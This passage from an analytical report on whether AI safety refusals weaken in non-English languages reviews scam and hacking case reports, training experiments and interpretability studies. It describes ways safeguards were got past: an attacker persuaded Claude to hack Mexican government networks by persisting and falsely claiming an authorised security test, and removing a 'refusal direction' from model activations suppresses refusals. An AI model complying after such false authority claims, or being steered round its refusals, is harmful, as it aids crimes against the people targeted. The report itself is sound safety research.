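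The report contains two direct comparisons between English and Russian, each with one reply per language. In one, Hagen and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o mini for technical details of its own session. The English reply gave its location as Washington and listed most of the details as unavailable, while the Russian reply gave its location as Moscow and filled in every detail, including network addresses and the start of an access key.

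The model almost certainly made these details up rather than revealing real ones. One of the two addresses is a common default for home routers, and the other comes from a block that engineers reserve for examples in documentation. Hagen and colleagues warn that some of the details models gave in this test were hallucinations. So the model was more likely to invent an answer in Russian, which is a real difference between languages but not a difference in refusing harmful requests.

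In the other comparison, the model listed options for the gender field of a form, giving 20 in Russian and five in English. Hagen and colleagues report no test of criminal requests in either language, so their work provides very little support for Trend Micro's claim about Patriot Bait.

### Scam networks that needed a translator

Organised scammers use chatbots in many languages, but mostly to translate and to write messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two networks of ChatGPT accounts that very likely operated from Cambodia.

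One network ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Social media ads led the men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and then to Telegram, where scammers pressured them to pay for a series of "missions". The network used ChatGPT to write promotional texts, translate the emotional messages that kept victims paying, and translate between its Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. When asking ChatGPT for tax advice, some users gave their occupation as "scammer".

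The other network targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. Its members posed as lawyers or US officials who could recover the money for a fee. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims, sometimes asking for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer.

A scammer who asks for a polite English version of a Chinese message is making a request that a model should normally fulfill. Most people who make such requests are honest, and a single message often isn't enough to identify a scammer. OpenAI reports no refusals in either case. Closing the safety gap would therefore do little to stop this kind of use.

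In one of the more suspicious requests, the network of fake lawyers had OpenAI's models make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. A model might well refuse to do that in English, so switching languages could have helped. But OpenAI doesn't say which language the scammers used or whether they had tried another.

OpenAI's next scam report, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026), describes another Cambodian network, probably based in or near the border city of Poipet. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. They translated conversations with victims and generated images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI again does not state the language of the prompts or mention any refusals.

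The network also kept records of its workers' debts and fines, and detention and attempts to escape came up in some conversations. OpenAI points out that some of the people running these scams may be victims of trafficking. They may not have chosen the tools or languages they used.

Translation was already the usual pattern in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), scammers mostly used the company's models to run familiar scams more efficiently. One network wrote a group chat in Chinese between a supposed investment expert and several enthusiastic customers, needed ChatGPT only to translate it in one go, and then acted it out on WhatsApp to impress a newcomer.

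### Software built for scam compounds

Some scammers use AI models only through other software, not directly through a chatbot. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, worked with the Associated Press to interview scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and then examined the software they used. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) reports the results for two sets of tools, both of which have commercial AI models built in.

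One of the tools, KT Smart Translation, lets a user chat with people on 14 social media platforms in more than 100 languages. It can also translate the conversations into Chinese at any time, so that a Chinese-speaking overseer can check on the workers. The software offers translation through ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL and the Korean service Papago. A scammer can therefore get translations without using a chatbot, and could switch to one of the other three services if ChatGPT refused to translate something.

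KT Smart Translation also contains four chatbots, including one based on GPT-4 that helps the user play a role, such as an expert in some industry. All four seem to reply in Chinese by default, even when the user writes in another language. Di Girolamo takes this as a sign that Chinese speakers built the software for other Chinese speakers, which is the most natural explanation. Nothing suggests that the developers chose Chinese because GPT-4 refuses fewer requests in that language.

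CloudSeven, a program for monitoring workers, offers more than 20 models and providers from American, French and Chinese companies. A user whose request is refused can switch to another model, which is easier than rewriting the request in another language. Di Girolamo doesn't say that scammers switched models to avoid refusals. The study analysed the tools and parts of their code, but not scammers' prompts or the models' answers, so it can't measure how often models refused.

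### Refusals in Russian, Korean and Chinese

OpenAI's 2025 report provides some evidence that writing in another language is not enough to get past a chatbot's safeguards. It describes a Russian-speaking malware developer with links to criminal groups. ChatGPT refused his direct requests for malicious code. He got around this by obtaining code that also has legitimate uses, not by changing languages, and probably assembled the malware himself. OpenAI calls him a Russian-language operator, which suggests that he wrote in Russian, but it doesn't say so outright.

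The same report describes a group that wrote mainly in Korean and another that wrote in Chinese. Both worked on malware and phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or other information. OpenAI says that in all three cyber cases its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". Readers can't check this claim because the company doesn't publish the requests or a refusal rate for each language, and it has an interest in reporting that its safeguards worked.

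The Chinese-speaking group used ChatGPT to write and edit phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, including changes of tone and regional wording. OpenAI concludes that the group gained fluency and speed, not new ways to attack. Fluency is still valuable in phishing, because clumsy language is one of the things that make people suspicious.

A refusal doesn't always prevent the harm either. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help someone with ties to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user probably wrote in Chinese, since the prompts OpenAI quotes contain Chinese terms. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports that the user asked ChatGPT to edit mentioned Chinese models running on the group's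 own computers.

### The theft of Mexican government data

The most damaging of these cases was a theft of data from the Mexican government. Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) reports, based on research by the Israeli security startup Gambit Security, that an unknown person used Spanish prompts to have Anthropic's chatbot Claude find and exploit weaknesses in government networks.

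Several other publications mention the Spanish prompts, but all of them rely on Gambit's findings. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) has the same text as Bloomberg, and Schneier quotes the same sentence in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. There's no particular reason to doubt the detail, since Spanish would be an obvious choice for someone attacking Mexican systems, but no second group of investigators has confirmed it.

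The accounts also differ on the number of attackers and the duration of the activity. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* attributes the theft to a group, whereas VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026), which summarises Gambit's full April report, describes one attacker. Bloomberg reports that the activity lasted about a month from December, while VPN Central reports that it continued until mid-February.

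The theft was clearly enormous, but the 195 million stolen identities reported by the Los Angeles Times are probably a count of records rather than people. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the total must include dead people or several records for the same person.

Claude initially refused, which is the most useful detail for the question of language. According to the Los Angeles Times, it wouldn't help with the hacking or with hiding the attacker's tracks. Schneier quotes a milder version, in which Claude warned the user about malicious intent and later complied. The attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts and eventually got Claude to comply by claiming that the work was an authorised security test. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks.

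If the early prompts were in Spanish like the rest, persistence and a false claim of authority got the attacker past the safeguards, not the use of Spanish. The man behind Patriot Bait also made a false claim of authority, a tactic that doesn't depend on Russian or Spanish. Claude might still have refused for longer in English, but nobody has published a test of that.

The attackers also used OpenAI's models, but accounts differ on how much the models helped. The Los Angeles Times reports that the attackers used ChatGPT for data analysis and for advice on moving through the networks, and VPN Central names GPT-4.1 as one of the two main tools. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Both could be true if the attacker also made requests that looked harmless, such as sorting a table of data, but outsiders can't confirm this without the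 prompts.

### How much weight the cases can bear

The cases compare as follows. None of the accounts includes a test of the same requests in English.

| Case | Language of the prompts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Bait | Mostly Russian, possibly some English | None reported |
| Two Cambodian networks, February 2026 | Not stated, but many were translation requests | None reported |
| Cambodian network, July 2026 | Not stated | None reported |
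| Malware developer, 2025 | Probably Russian | Yes, for direct requests |
| Two malware and phishing groups, 2025 | Korean and Chinese | Yes, according to OpenAI's general statement |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Probably Chinese | Yes |
| Mexican data theft | Spanish | Yes, at first |

Investigators usually record an offender's language because it helps to identify the offender. OpenAI noticed that users from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China instead of the traditional ones common in Hong Kong, and inferred that they were really on the mainland. Language isn't a perfect guide to identity, though. OpenAI thinks another account was run from Russia, but its user wrote mainly in English. Investigators don't need to establish whether the language affected the model's answers to use it in this way.

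A non-English prompt is weak evidence of a jailbreak, because many criminals would write in other languages even if it gave them no advantage. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little one such case should change our minds. Suppose that 70% of criminal users write in another language if it gives them no advantage, and 80% do if it helps. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it helps should change by a factor of

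0.80 / 0.70 ≈ 1.14

Someone who started at 50% would move to about 53% after learning that a criminal had written in Russian.

If a chatbot refused a request in English and then answered the same request in another language, that would be much stronger evidence that switching languages helps. If this were five times as likely when switching helps as when it doesn't, the same person's estimate would rise from 50% to 83%. It still wouldn't be proof, because a model's answers vary and asking again in English might have worked too.

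Developers could search the logs of banned accounts for refused English requests that the user then repeated in another language, and publish how many there were and how many succeeded. This would show whether criminals try this method, which none of the published cases does. The search would miss people who switch accounts or start in another language because they have heard that it works, so the count would be a minimum.

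Case reports are also a poor guide to how common these crimes are, because they cover only the crimes someone noticed. OpenAI began its July investigation after a tip from WhatsApp, and Trend Micro found Patriot Bait because the man left his files exposed. Careful criminals make fewer such mistakes, and companies choose which of the cases they find to publish.

This selection may leave out the cases most relevant to this report. If a developer's monitoring works worse in Zulu or Burmese than in English, misuse in those languages is less likely to be discovered. The published cases mostly involve languages with a lot of web text, so we can learn little from them about the languages in which the experiments found the largest gaps. But far more people can write Russian, Spanish or Chinese than Zulu, so we would expect most cases to be in large languages even if monitoring worked equally well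 in every language.

The companies that write the reports have their own interests. Trend Micro and Gambit sell protection against attacks, which gives them a reason to make AI crime look alarming. Trend Micro ends its account of Patriot Bait with search instructions for customers of its product. OpenAI has a reason to make its safeguards look good. Still, Trend Micro published the disappointing result of the token sale, and OpenAI repeatedly says it can't verify the scammers' claims about their earnings, so the reports aren't mere advertising. But often the only source for how much money offenders made is their own messages, in which they may exaggerate.

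## Training experiments: how far safety learned in English carries over

The usual explanation for the language gap is that refusal training covers far less than pretraining does, so there are requests a model can answer well but never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, calls this mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that with so little safety data, a model tends to overfit to the patterns in its training examples.

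*Jailbroken* also describes a second weakness, competing objectives. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and a jailbreak text can set helpfulness against safety. Translating a request exploits only the first weakness, the mismatch. In Deng and colleagues' tests, translation combined with an English jailbreak text got more unsafe answers than either did alone, possibly because the combination exploits both weaknesses.

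If mismatched generalisation explains the language gap, a model without refusal training should be about equally harmful in every language, and refusal training should then create the gap. The remedy would be what Wei and colleagues call safety-capability parity. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that this means making safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. The obvious way to do that across languages is to add refusal training in the neglected ones.

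### Refusal training in ten languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried this on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They machine-translated a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers so that it covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

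The researchers first fine-tuned the model on good answers in all ten languages, then added preference training with a reward model trained on the same languages. For comparison, they tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2. Meta hasn't said which languages its safety data covered.

Their "following rate" is the share of replies that address the request, whether by answering or refusing. The "harmful rate" is the share of those replies that give a harmful answer.

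| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Harmful rate: high-resource | Harmful rate: low-resource | Following rate: high-resource | Following rate: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuned in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then preference-trained | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

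The results fit the first prediction well. The two groups of languages differed by only 3 points before safety training, by 13 points after the ten-language fine-tuning, and by 21 points in Meta's version.

The remedy did much worse. Fine-tuning used balanced data across the ten languages, yet it lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by only 10 in the others. (The paper prints 23 points for the high-resource group, apparently because it subtracted from the low-resource starting rate.)

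Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language improved refusals only in high-resource languages, and training in a low-resource language did little to improve them in either group. They conclude that the problem probably starts in pretraining, which includes too little text in low-resource languages for the model to learn much from later examples.

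Bad translation could produce the same pattern. One fairly small translation model supplied both the training examples and the test requests, and translated the replies back into English for scoring. If its Igbo was poor, Llama 2 was both trained and tested on poor Igbo. The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from scarce pretraining text and how much from bad examples.

The harmful rate also leaves out irrelevant replies, which were very common in the low-resource languages. Multiplying it by the model's following rate gives the approximate share of all requests that got a harmful answer. For Meta's version, that share is 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. It is lower in the low-resource languages even though the model refused only 16% of all requests there, compared with about 58% in the high-resource languages, because most of the other replies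 missed the point of the request.

The same adjustment applies to the paper's main result for GPT-4, a harmful rate of 35% in low-resource languages and 1% in high-resource ones. The nine low-resource languages in the detailed results average 30%. When irrelevant replies are counted, about 22% of requests in those languages got a harmful answer, which is still far above the 1% in high-resource languages.

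### A reward model no better than a coin flip

Preference training made the model less safe, although it was expected to improve on fine-tuning. The rate of harmful responses rose from 57.4% to 66.0% in high-resource languages and from 70.6% to 78.0% in low-resource ones.

To find out why, Shen and colleagues tested whether the reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score. It did so for 63.3% of pairs in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. A technique meant to strengthen reward models raised these figures to 65.9% and 49.9%.

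Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so the reward model had learned nothing useful about which answer was better in the low-resource languages. Suppose it compares a refusal with a harmful answer 1,000 times, and each comparison pushes the chatbot equally hard towards the higher-scoring answer. At 63.3% accuracy, 633 pushes go towards refusing and 367 towards complying, a net 266 towards refusing. At 49.4%, the split is 494 to 506, so the pushes nearly cancel out.

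In real training, a reward model can judge safety no better than chance and still consistently score answers higher for something irrelevant, such as length. The chatbot then learns to write longer answers.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, based mainly on this experiment, in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They report that reward models are 49% to 50% accurate in low-resource languages and conclude that safety training after pretraining is "structurally ineffective" there. They also cite work by Gureja and colleagues on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of reward models, but acknowledge that the accuracy figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs independent replication in more languages.

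Elsewhere, Lucas and colleagues use the figure much less cautiously. They say reward models perform at chance "regardless of model scale", which an experiment on one size of Llama 2 can't show. They also cite Shen and colleagues for the behaviour of GPT-5 in Javanese, although that paper tested GPT-4 and came out well before GPT-5.

The experiment doesn't support calling later training "structurally ineffective" either. Meta's chat version had a harmful rate 23 points below the untrained model's in the low-resource languages, so later training can help. Preference training also backfired in the high-resource languages, where the reward model was better than chance. A useless reward signal may well explain the failure in Igbo, but something else must have gone wrong as well.

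Lucas and colleagues say they would change their minds if a reward model trained only on high-resource languages scored equally well in low-resource ones, if better tokenization closed the accuracy gap by itself, or if multilingual preference training matched the gains they attribute to adding safety material during pretraining.

### How strong the case against pretraining is

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining directly by comparing Llama 2 with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual text. They gave both models the same fine-tuning in ten languages.

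| Harmful rate after fine-tuning | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| ALMA | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 points |

Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that multilingual pretraining helps, and it did lower both rates, but by the same 2.4 points, so the gap didn't narrow. If scarce text were the main cause of the gap, we would expect the low-resource languages to improve more, unless the extra pretraining included too little text in those languages to make a difference.

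*All Languages Matter* (2023) provides some indirect evidence. It found that the chat version of Llama 2 was less safe in English than Vicuna, a chatbot built on the first Llama, but safer in other languages. The paper attributes this to Llama 2's stronger underlying model. That is plausible, since better pretraining could help refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, but the two chatbots were also fine-tuned differently.

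Lucas and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of pretraining by staying within English and testing 20 guard models on 50 dialects. Accuracy averaged 82.8% in Standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the overall gap to at most 0.2 points. But the guard models still missed harmful text 5.6 to 6.4 points more often for speakers of six dialects.

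They present the remaining difference as proof that later training can't fully make up for pretraining. It seems to me at least as important that the overall gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that later training can close most of the gap when the model already knows the language. English dialects share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so a similar result in Igbo would be far more surprising.

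Lemofouet and colleagues reasonably list scarce pretraining text and scarce native-language preference data as separate causes, but the two usually occur in the same languages and are hard to tell apart without a controlled experiment. A convincing test would add a known amount of Igbo text to one copy of a model but not to another, then give both the same well-translated refusal training, but none of these studies did that.

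### English training that did carry over

Some safety training in English carries over to other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several open models on 24,576 pairs of English text continuations, with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation in each pair. They used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training without a separate reward model.

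They then gave the models the openings of texts in 17 languages and had them write 25 short continuations of each. Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the openings. After training, it did so for 3.9%. For four larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rate fell from 49–64% to 15–23%. The drop was smaller probably because their training method adjusted less than 2% of their parameters.

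Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons. Several of these raise the probability of related offensive words in many languages at once. Turning down all 36, without training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English training had weakened the same neurons, so it reduced toxicity in the other languages too.

The effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Its strength across languages correlated (0.73) with how closely the model's internal representation of a sentence matched that of its English translation. Both findings support the idea that pretraining limits how far English safety training can carry over, although the languages with the least text also tend to be less similar to English.

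According to Ifebi and colleagues, Poppi and colleagues found in 2025 that damage to a model's safety in one language also carries over to others.

### Why toxicity may transfer better than refusal

Li and colleagues contrast their result with the weak transfer of refusals in earlier studies, but part of the difference comes from the choice of languages. Their automatic toxicity scorer supported only high- and medium-resource languages, and Aziz and colleagues found that refusals also carried over fairly well to such languages. These results don't show whether English toxicity training would work in a low-resource language such as Yoruba.

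Reducing toxicity and refusing harmful requests are also different tasks. A model can become less toxic by avoiding certain words and themes, whatever the user wrote. To refuse properly, it has to infer what the user wants, classify that as harmful and decline instead of answering. A harmful request may contain no offensive words, and polite, fluent instructions for a fraud would get a low toxicity score.

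A model that refuses harmful requests must still answer harmless ones. The toxicity test had no equivalent requirement, so a model that became blander in every language would have passed. Li and colleagues did check for side effects, and found that the continuations became somewhat less fluent but one model's scores on general tests in four languages hardly changed.

Toxicity training doesn't always transfer either. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little transfer with supervised fine-tuning on translation models. They also describe mixed results for other tasks. Preference training with English reward models improved summaries in other languages, but mostly English preference training worsened answers to questions in other languages. To compare toxicity with refusal fairly, researchers would need to train one model on both in English and test both in the same languages,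 including some with very little text available.

### Separating the causes in finished models

Outside researchers can't retrain commercial chatbots, but they can look for patterns in the failures. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the MultiJail requests to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They varied the models' randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and ran every request ten times in each of ten languages on each configuration. This produced about 1.9 million responses.

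They analysed the responses with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the models are the students, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) and the other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | What it measures |
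|---|---|
| θ | How safely the model responds in general |
| δ | How much that changes for this model in this language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language is in general |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language, beyond the general effect |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

If α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 1, the model responds safely 88% of the time in English, where δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. In another language, a δ of −0.3 and a γ of 0.2 lower that to 82%. If the request also has a τ of 1.5, the rate falls to 50%. An average over requests would show only that the model was less safe in that language.

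To separate failures due to the language from failures due to the request, Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale using 40 requests that produced similar results in every language. They also set up the calculation to keep τ near zero unless the data clearly supported another value.

They don't divide the overall gap into percentage shares for each cause, but in their estimates no single term dwarfs the others: δ averages about −0.26, γ reaches about 0.7 in either direction, and the typical size of τ is 0.46.

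The reported percentages apply only to τ, the part specific to a particular request in a particular language. Translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ, and language and type of harm together explain 8.2%. Most of the rest seems to depend on the individual request. It isn't random noise, because two halves of the data gave very similar values (a correlation of 0.90).

Translation errors matter much more among the extreme cases. One request, about starting a car without its key, accounts for seven of the 15 highest values of τ, including the top five. The Bengali translation was about warming up a car instead. Zhang and colleagues report that the highest values cluster in physical crimes, and that theft has the highest average, at 4.02. Without the seven entries for the car request, the average for theft would be about 2.1, near the bottom of their list.

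Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to US-specific things such as Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening or more formal in the second language. Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches only as a possible cause, which is sensible given the small sample.

Their checks also raise doubts about MultiJail. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 106 of 945 translations (11%), although the dataset's creators had used native translators. A judge model rated 45 of the 315 English requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading, so answering one of those isn't necessarily a failure.

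The method's main limitation for the dispute about training is that a low θ or δ could mean that the model understands a language poorly, that its developer gave it little refusal training in that language, or both. The method can show where a finished model fails, but it can't trace the failure to pretraining or to later training.

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Counting each model once, 6 of 16 were least safe in English, so the pattern isn't just a result of testing some models in many settings. Across the Grok models, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Replies showing that a model had failed to understand the language were too rare to explain the difference. The pattern also appeared in a second set of requests,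 which included several other languages.

MultiJail includes only three low-resource languages, so these results don't contradict the collapse in Yoruba or Amharic in small open models. But they show that a model isn't always safest in English, although the simplest version of mismatched generalisation predicts that it would be. Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation but suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. If a developer trained a model mostly in English to comply with more requests, that compliance might carry over to other languages as unevenly as refusals do.

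## Measurements inside the model: recognising harm and refusing it

A chatbot that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The two failures look the same in a transcript but need different fixes. A model that misses the harm probably needs to learn more Amharic, which would fit Shen and colleagues' view that the problem starts in pretraining. If the model recognises the harm, a modest amount of later training or adjustment might be enough to make it refuse.

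Researchers distinguish recognising harm from refusing it by examining the numbers a model computes while it reads a request. In this work, a model "recognises" harm if those numbers differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests, whether or not it understands why a request is harmful.

### The harmfulness direction and score

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activation, which holds what the model has computed about the text so far. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its answer.

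They average the activations of many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Dividing the result by its own length gives the harmfulness direction, *v*, which has length one:

*v* = (*μ*_harmful − *μ*_harmless) / ‖*μ*_harmful − *μ*_harmless‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt *x* is the projection of its activation *h*(*x*) on that direction:

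*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which falls between the harmless average's score of −0.2 and the harmful average's score of 4.8.

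The usual measure of how well the score separates the two groups is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

### One refusal direction for many languages

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal in English. Removing it suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether the same direction works in other languages. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to create PolyRefuse, a dataset that Aziz and colleagues later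 extended for their own tests.

Removing the English direction made the models far more compliant with harmful requests in the other languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had a similar effect. In languages where a model normally refuses reliably, which Wang and colleagues call safety-aligned, compliance rose to around 90% or more. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, so these models don't seem to have a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

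That makes the language gap harder to explain, since a shared refusal mechanism ought to work in every language. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier step of recognising harm. In English, harmful and harmless prompts form two distinct clusters of activations, but in other languages the clusters are less separate, so the refusal signal is weaker.

They measured this with the silhouette score. If *a* is a prompt's average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to those in the other cluster, its silhouette is

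(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The average over all prompts is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The results for three of the languages fit the explanation only in part:

| | English | German | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: complied with harmful requests | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: silhouette | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: complied with harmful requests | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
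| Qwen2.5-7B: silhouette | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B: complied with harmful requests | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B: silhouette | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Separation was best in English on all three models. But on Llama and Qwen it was better in Yoruba than in German, even though the models refused well in German and badly in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster close to the harmless one, which would raise the silhouette score without making the two clusters easy to tell apart. If so, the silhouette score is poor evidence for their explanation.

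The individual prompts give better evidence. In the model's activations, the harmful prompts it answered lay between the cluster of harmless prompts and the harmful prompts it refused. When the team shifted the activations of the answered prompts towards those of the refused ones, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts it had previously answered.

Yoruba was also the exception when they added the refusal direction. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Yoruba was the only low-resource language they tested, so they could not tell whether other low-resource languages would behave the same way.

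### Recognised but below the threshold

Aziz and colleagues tested six low-resource languages on the same three models and reached a different conclusion. They calculated a single direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values in low-resource languages were well above chance. In several cases, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts well even though the model rarely refused in that language.

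The same harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses.

A model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well and still refuse few of the harmful ones. As an invented example, suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that the model refuses any prompt scoring above 2.

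| | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmless prompts | −1 | −1 |
| Average score of harmful prompts | 3 | 1.5 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 84% | 31% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.96 |

The AUC hardly falls because it depends on how harmful prompts score relative to harmless ones, not on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 in the low-resource language, the model would again refuse 84% of harmful prompts, but it would also refuse 7% of harmless ones.

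When Aziz and colleagues used the scores to classify low-resource prompts, thresholds carried over from high-resource languages often worked badly, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples of each kind from the new language often improved them. This result from real data also fits the account above, because so few examples can do little more than reset a threshold.

The team also added the direction to the model's activations at increasing strengths. This restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although Qwen needed a larger addition there than in high-resource languages. The result shows that the refusal mechanism works in those languages if its input is strong enough. It is much weaker evidence that the models recognise harm, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The main evidence for recognition is therefore the AUC.

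Some requests still got an answer after the direction was added. To sort these failures, Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They then added the direction only when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful.

| Harmful prompts still not refused | Labelled harmless, so nothing added | Labelled harmful, but not refused after the addition |
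|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Qwen's failures in Amharic are the most striking. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts as harmful, so the model contained information about the harm. Yet 52.1% of all the harmful prompts still got through after the team added the direction to push the model towards refusal. The team used the same strength in every language, though, and Qwen may have needed a stronger push in Amharic.

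The paper's title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, claims more than these results show. The text makes the narrower, better supported claim that a total lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. It also acknowledges that languages in which harmful and harmless prompts are poorly separated may need better representations.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

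A high AUC means only that a model's activations differ between two particular sets of prompts. In PolyRefuse, the harmful prompts are mostly instructions to do something plainly criminal, and the harmless ones come from a general collection of everyday tasks. The sets differ in topic, phrasing and length as well as harm, so a score could separate them based on any of these differences.

Balani and Panda (2026) make this objection to Aziz and colleagues in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They compared two tests in English and nine other languages. The easy test, much like PolyRefuse, used harmful prompts from AdvBench and unrelated everyday instructions. The hard test took both harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest, where the harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. For example, a question about how to kill a computer process sounds harmful but is not. For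 each test, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on English activations and applied it unchanged to the other languages.

| AUC on Qwen2.5-7B | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The hard test barely changed the probe's performance in French, but in Amharic the probe did little better than chance. Results on a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, were very similar.

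Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.688 on the easy English test. For comparable prompts, 0.688 is therefore a better baseline than the usual 0.5, and an AUC of 0.85 is still well above it.

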